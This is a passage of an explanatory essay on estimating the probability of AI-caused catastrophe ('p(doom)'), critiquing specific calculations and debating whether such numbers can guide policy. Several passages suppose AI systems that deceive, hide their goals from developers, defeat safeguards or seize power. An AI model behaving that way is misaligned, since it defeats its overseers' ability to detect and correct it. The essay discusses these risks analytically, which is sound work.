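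The way the steps combine is harder to defend. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives about 19%, but the published total is 30.6%. One can reproduce that total by applying the 20% chance of no peace to every future in which very capable AI is aligned or harmless, whether or not anyone had to work at aligning it. About 12 of the 30.6 percentage points then come from futures without a hostile AI. Elena's misuse route covers roughly the same futures, and she gave it 3%. Robins told Shapira that his figure for peace was "an 80% based on vibes", so one of the most influential inputs had almost no argument behind it.

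The three final adjustments have worse problems. Robins called them Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but those multiply odds, and he multiplied the probability. Applied to the odds, the same factors would have given 3.8%. Trying extreme inputs, as Elena does, would have exposed the error. The factors multiply to 0.09, so even if the earlier steps had put the probability of doom at 100%, the answer would have been only 9%.

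Shapira also questioned whether humanity's survival so far was evidence. By 2025, someone in a world that ends in 2027 would have seen as many failed prophecies as someone in a world that lasts. Robins accepted that the factor wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning, but he still wanted to give the record some weight. The factors also overlap, since superforecasters presumably know that earlier prophecies failed.

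During the debate, Robins weakened the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his estimate rose to 8%. The Anthropic paper had moved it only from 2.76% to 3.38%. His answer therefore depended much more on these quick adjustments than on the steps he had worked through. Shapira also noticed that the adjusted figure matched Robins's intuition of 3%. Robins replied that the same considerations had shaped his intuition, which may well be true but means the match was not an independent check on the estimate.

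In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins calls the old adjustment "completely wrong" and replaces it with a weighted average. He gives 40% weight to the 42.2% his steps now produce and 60% to the superforecasters' 0.88%. The average has the same form as Elena's correction, with a 40% chance that the argument is sound and a fallback of 0.88%. It is a clear improvement, but the 0.88% is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while his AGI step has a 2040 deadline. He also says that "doom" can mean extinction or something broader, but doesn't choose between them.

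Most of the rise came from the change of method, not from new evidence about AI. Applying the new weights to the original 30.6% gives 12.8%, which accounts for about 10 of the nearly 15 points. The rest is the net effect of changes to the steps. Robins became surer that AGI was coming and less hopeful that intelligence brings goodness, and both changes raised the estimate. But he also raised the chance of stopping a dangerous system from 20% to 30%, because recent incidents had made companies and officials pay attention.

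That still leaves a 70% chance that people fail to stop a misaligned system, compared with Elena's 30%. This difference is the largest reason his steps lead to a so much higher estimate of the risk from an AI takeover than hers.

### Writing the estimate up

If Elena published only "7.8%", a reader who disagreed wouldn't know where to begin. Listing her reasons wouldn't be enough either. A reader of *My AI vibes are shifting* complained that it wasn't clear why the considerations listed there should lower p(doom) from 5% to 1%. Elena can avoid this by publishing her table of inputs and saying which input each reason affects. She should also round the answer to 8%, since none of her inputs is precise enough to support a decimal place. Her summary, still using illustrative numbers, might read:

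> I think there is about an 8% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2050, meaning that humanity goes extinct or permanently and severely loses control of its future. This allows for whatever precautions people actually take. I assume a 90% chance of AI better than top experts at most tasks by then, and a 30% chance that my argument is unsound, in which case my estimate would be 3%. Changing one input at a time gives a range of 4% to 14%, but changing several together could take the estimate below 1% or above 30%. It depends most on whether AI systems that behave well now will still do so when they could gain by behaving badly, and whether people could stop the ones that don't. I can't fully answer two objections. One is that training on human writing and feedback gives AI roughly human values, which would make my estimate too high. The other is that a deceptive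 system could defeat all our safeguards in the same way, which would make it too low.

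## Whether the resulting number can be trusted

Elena's readers can see how she reached 8% and say which input they would change, but that doesn't make the figure accurate. Some critics think that no amount of care could justify a number like this, and that publishing one misleads people.

### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most detailed case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody can give a sceptic a good reason to accept any particular figure for existential risk from AI. Such a reason would have to come from past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record. They don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, and on that point they largely agree with Scott Alexander, who defends the practice in *In Continued Defense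 Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* with examples such as people landing on Mars before 2050.

Past cases vary in how closely they resemble the event being estimated. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% if it were based on a different set of past drivers, which is good enough for insurance. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a Greek exit would have resembled other failed negotiations and withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

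A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. By contrast, Elena's 0.3 for AI systems seizing power and the 70% chance she gives her argument of being sound are judgements, not measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

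Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts, judged by Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, which lets luck outweigh the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. A simpler test uses one forecaster. If she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, she has probably been too pessimistic, because if her forecasts were right, the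 chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But nobody has a record of 300 settled questions that resemble an AI takeover.

### What listeners hear

Gold is more concerned about the effect on the public. Most people who hear Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, say "10%" assume it is an expert estimate, like those epidemiologists gave during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, while Hubinger had nothing comparable and left college only in 2019. Gold accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but thinks these people should leave probabilities out when they warn the public.

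The spread of the estimates makes the appeal to expertise look weaker. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares the experts to cardiologists who study the same scans and disagree about whether the chance of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%. A patient would have little reason to trust any of them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She also describes Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030, although he had said within the next decade, so an estimate's time frame can easily change when other people repeat it.

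### An unknown risk is not a low one

If the critics are right that nobody has good grounds for any figure, the risk is unknown, but not necessarily low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high, and how the two writers could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary if the risk is so uncertain.

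They also list several reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to the AI safety community, and many forecasters belong to circles that already worry about existential risk. But there are also biases in the other direction. People who build AI for a living have a motive to believe their work is safe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, whose risk estimates are among the lowest, had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had.

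Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk. They set this possibility aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions and therefore have to defend those estimates. That may be a fair rule for a debate about legislation, but it doesn't help someone estimate the risk.

Criticism of the numbers cannot refute the arguments behind them. The possibility that training produces a deceptive system is a reason for concern even if no one can say how likely it is. A critic who thinks the danger is small still has to say which premise is doubtful and why. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they object to the numbers and not to discussing how things might go wrong.

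Defenders add that people who refuse to state a number usually rely on one anyway. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said her p(doom) of 15% made her an optimist, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. Words such as "negligible" and "serious" also express a probability, but listeners interpret them differently. Gold could fairly answer that people don't mistake vague words for measurements, as they can with numbers.

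### Evidence about accuracy

Nobody can check an estimate of existential risk directly, so the evidence about its accuracy comes from how forecasters answer other questions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. They might have a sensible reason to worry about all three, such as a belief that governments handle emergencies badly. But they might just be gloomier than other people, in which case part of their estimate for AI has nothing to do with AI.

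The forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Their skill at prediction could be a sign of good judgement. However, a group's answers are easier to predict for someone whose views are close to the group's, and the group could still be wrong.

Forecasters who are accurate on other subjects may not be accurate on AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. Like the tournament's settled questions, this one tested forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, not whether people would keep control of it. We still lack settled questions about control, such as whether developers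 catch a system that has been hiding its goals before it does damage.

### Whether estimating improves reasoning

An inaccurate estimate could still be worth making if making it helped people think more clearly. Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures does this. He notes that people also make forecasts to start conversations, get attention or build a reputation, and that even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. His example is a mainframe company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Its planners didn't consider whether that demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have shown them what to make.

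This is a good objection to exchanging bare totals, because someone who hears only "8%" doesn't know whether to worry more about a takeover or about misuse. It is weaker against Elena's full estimate, which separates those routes.

The evidence on reasoning is thin and mixed. The tournament changed few minds. But Liam Robins eventually replaced his faulty adjustment, and the fault would have been much harder to find in an essay without numbers. Multiplying likelihood ratios also slightly improved language models' forecasts, but the test was small.

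The claim that estimating probabilities improves reasoning is plausible but unproven. A proper test would randomly assign people to analyse the same arguments with or without estimating probabilities. Researchers could plant mistakes in the arguments, such as the same objection listed twice in different words, and count how many each group noticed. They could also check whether the group using probabilities became overconfident.

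### What a policy decision needs

Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to governments using these estimates. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to justify the restriction to those who wanted to use them, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an adequate justification. But people who never agreed to bear the risk of AI can make a similar complaint about a government that lets companies go ahead because it believes the danger is small.

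How much a decision depends on the number varies from one policy to another. If a precaution removes a given share of the risk, it is worth its cost when

probability of catastrophe > cost / (share removed × loss).

Suppose that independent audits of AI companies would remove 1% of the risk of extinction, and cost as much as saving 10,000 lives by other means. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the audits are worthwhile when the risk is above 10,000 / (0.01 × 8 billion), or 0.0125%. A long pause in AI development might remove half the risk but delay medicines and other benefits worth 40 million lives, so it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1%. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction would want the audits but not the pause, while someone who put the risk at 8% would want both.

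The example also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of reasoning. With billions of lives at stake, even a very small probability can justify a large sacrifice, and counting all the people who might be born would make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite. The smaller the probability, the more the decision depends on distinguishing values such as 0.01% and 0.0001%, which nobody can do for AI.

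A government also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase it. If so, a pause would be a mistake even if the risk were 30%, because it would raise the risk further.

Forecasting the effect of a policy is harder than forecasting an event, because a policy can be a sign of danger as well as a remedy for it, as with the strict new law that might worry Nadia. Alexander reports that the AI forecasters of about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, which nobody can do with the history of AI regulation.

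Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that forecasts of AI risk have no sensible starting point for such comparisons. Astronomers can estimate the danger asteroids would pose if people did nothing, and then how much a plan to deflect them would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so a forecast in which AI becomes more capable while nobody makes it safer is wholly unrealistic.

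Probabilities still have some use here, although the reader concluded that they have none. Elena avoids the problem by allowing for whatever precautions people actually take. To advise a government, she would have to estimate the risk under two realistic policies, such as present rules with and without compulsory audits. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* similarly recommends separating the risk under present conditions from the overall risk.

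### Alternatives to a single number

A range shows how much estimates differ, which a single figure can't. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. That whole range is above the 0.0125% needed to justify the audits in the example, so the experts within it could support the audits without agreeing on the risk. But the 1% needed to justify the pause falls inside the range, so the range doesn't settle whether the pause is justified. The ends of the range are also guesses, and giving a range doesn't make them more reliable.

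Ranking risks avoids errors that scale every estimate by the same factor. Suppose a pessimist puts the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war at 10%, 2% and 1%, and an optimist puts them at 0.1%, 0.02% and 0.01%. They disagree by a factor of 100 about each risk but rank them the same way. The ranking could help them decide what to study first, but not how much to spend in total or whether money would reduce the largest risk more than the others.

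Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. The dashboard of AI forecasts that Harford describes includes harms on the scale of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At launch, its four models gave probabilities between 1.5% and 7.5% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their records on the smaller harms could help a little in choosing between the models.

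But a smaller harm can still be too rare for a forecast of it to be checked. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would do little to show which rate was right.

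Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, but warn that a government may learn little even from precise ones. In 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought exam results were a poor guide to whether AI could even replace workers.

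A government can also look for policies that do well across many estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, a very different view from that of *AI 2027*. Yet in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) find policies that suit both views. These include keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, making developers disclose more, requiring independent audits and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring.

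Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. They propose a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems pursue the intended goals is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected. They also want to reform institutions rather than just protect them from change. For example, they would ask how to make drug trials faster, not just observe that trials will slow AI's benefits.

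One research plan includes regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, where success can't be checked automatically. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Success in later tests would be an early warning that AI might soon speed up its own development. A government could prepare its response to that warning without first agreeing on a probability of catastrophe.

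Resilience can also be assessed without such a probability. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using sets of indicators to judge how vulnerable a country is to advanced AI and how well it could cope. But resilience helps most with disasters that leave people able to recover, and it may do little once a hostile system has permanent control. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may be content with audits and better emergency planning, while someone who puts it at 30% will probably want those and far more. A government deciding whether to go further therefore has to judge how large the risk is.
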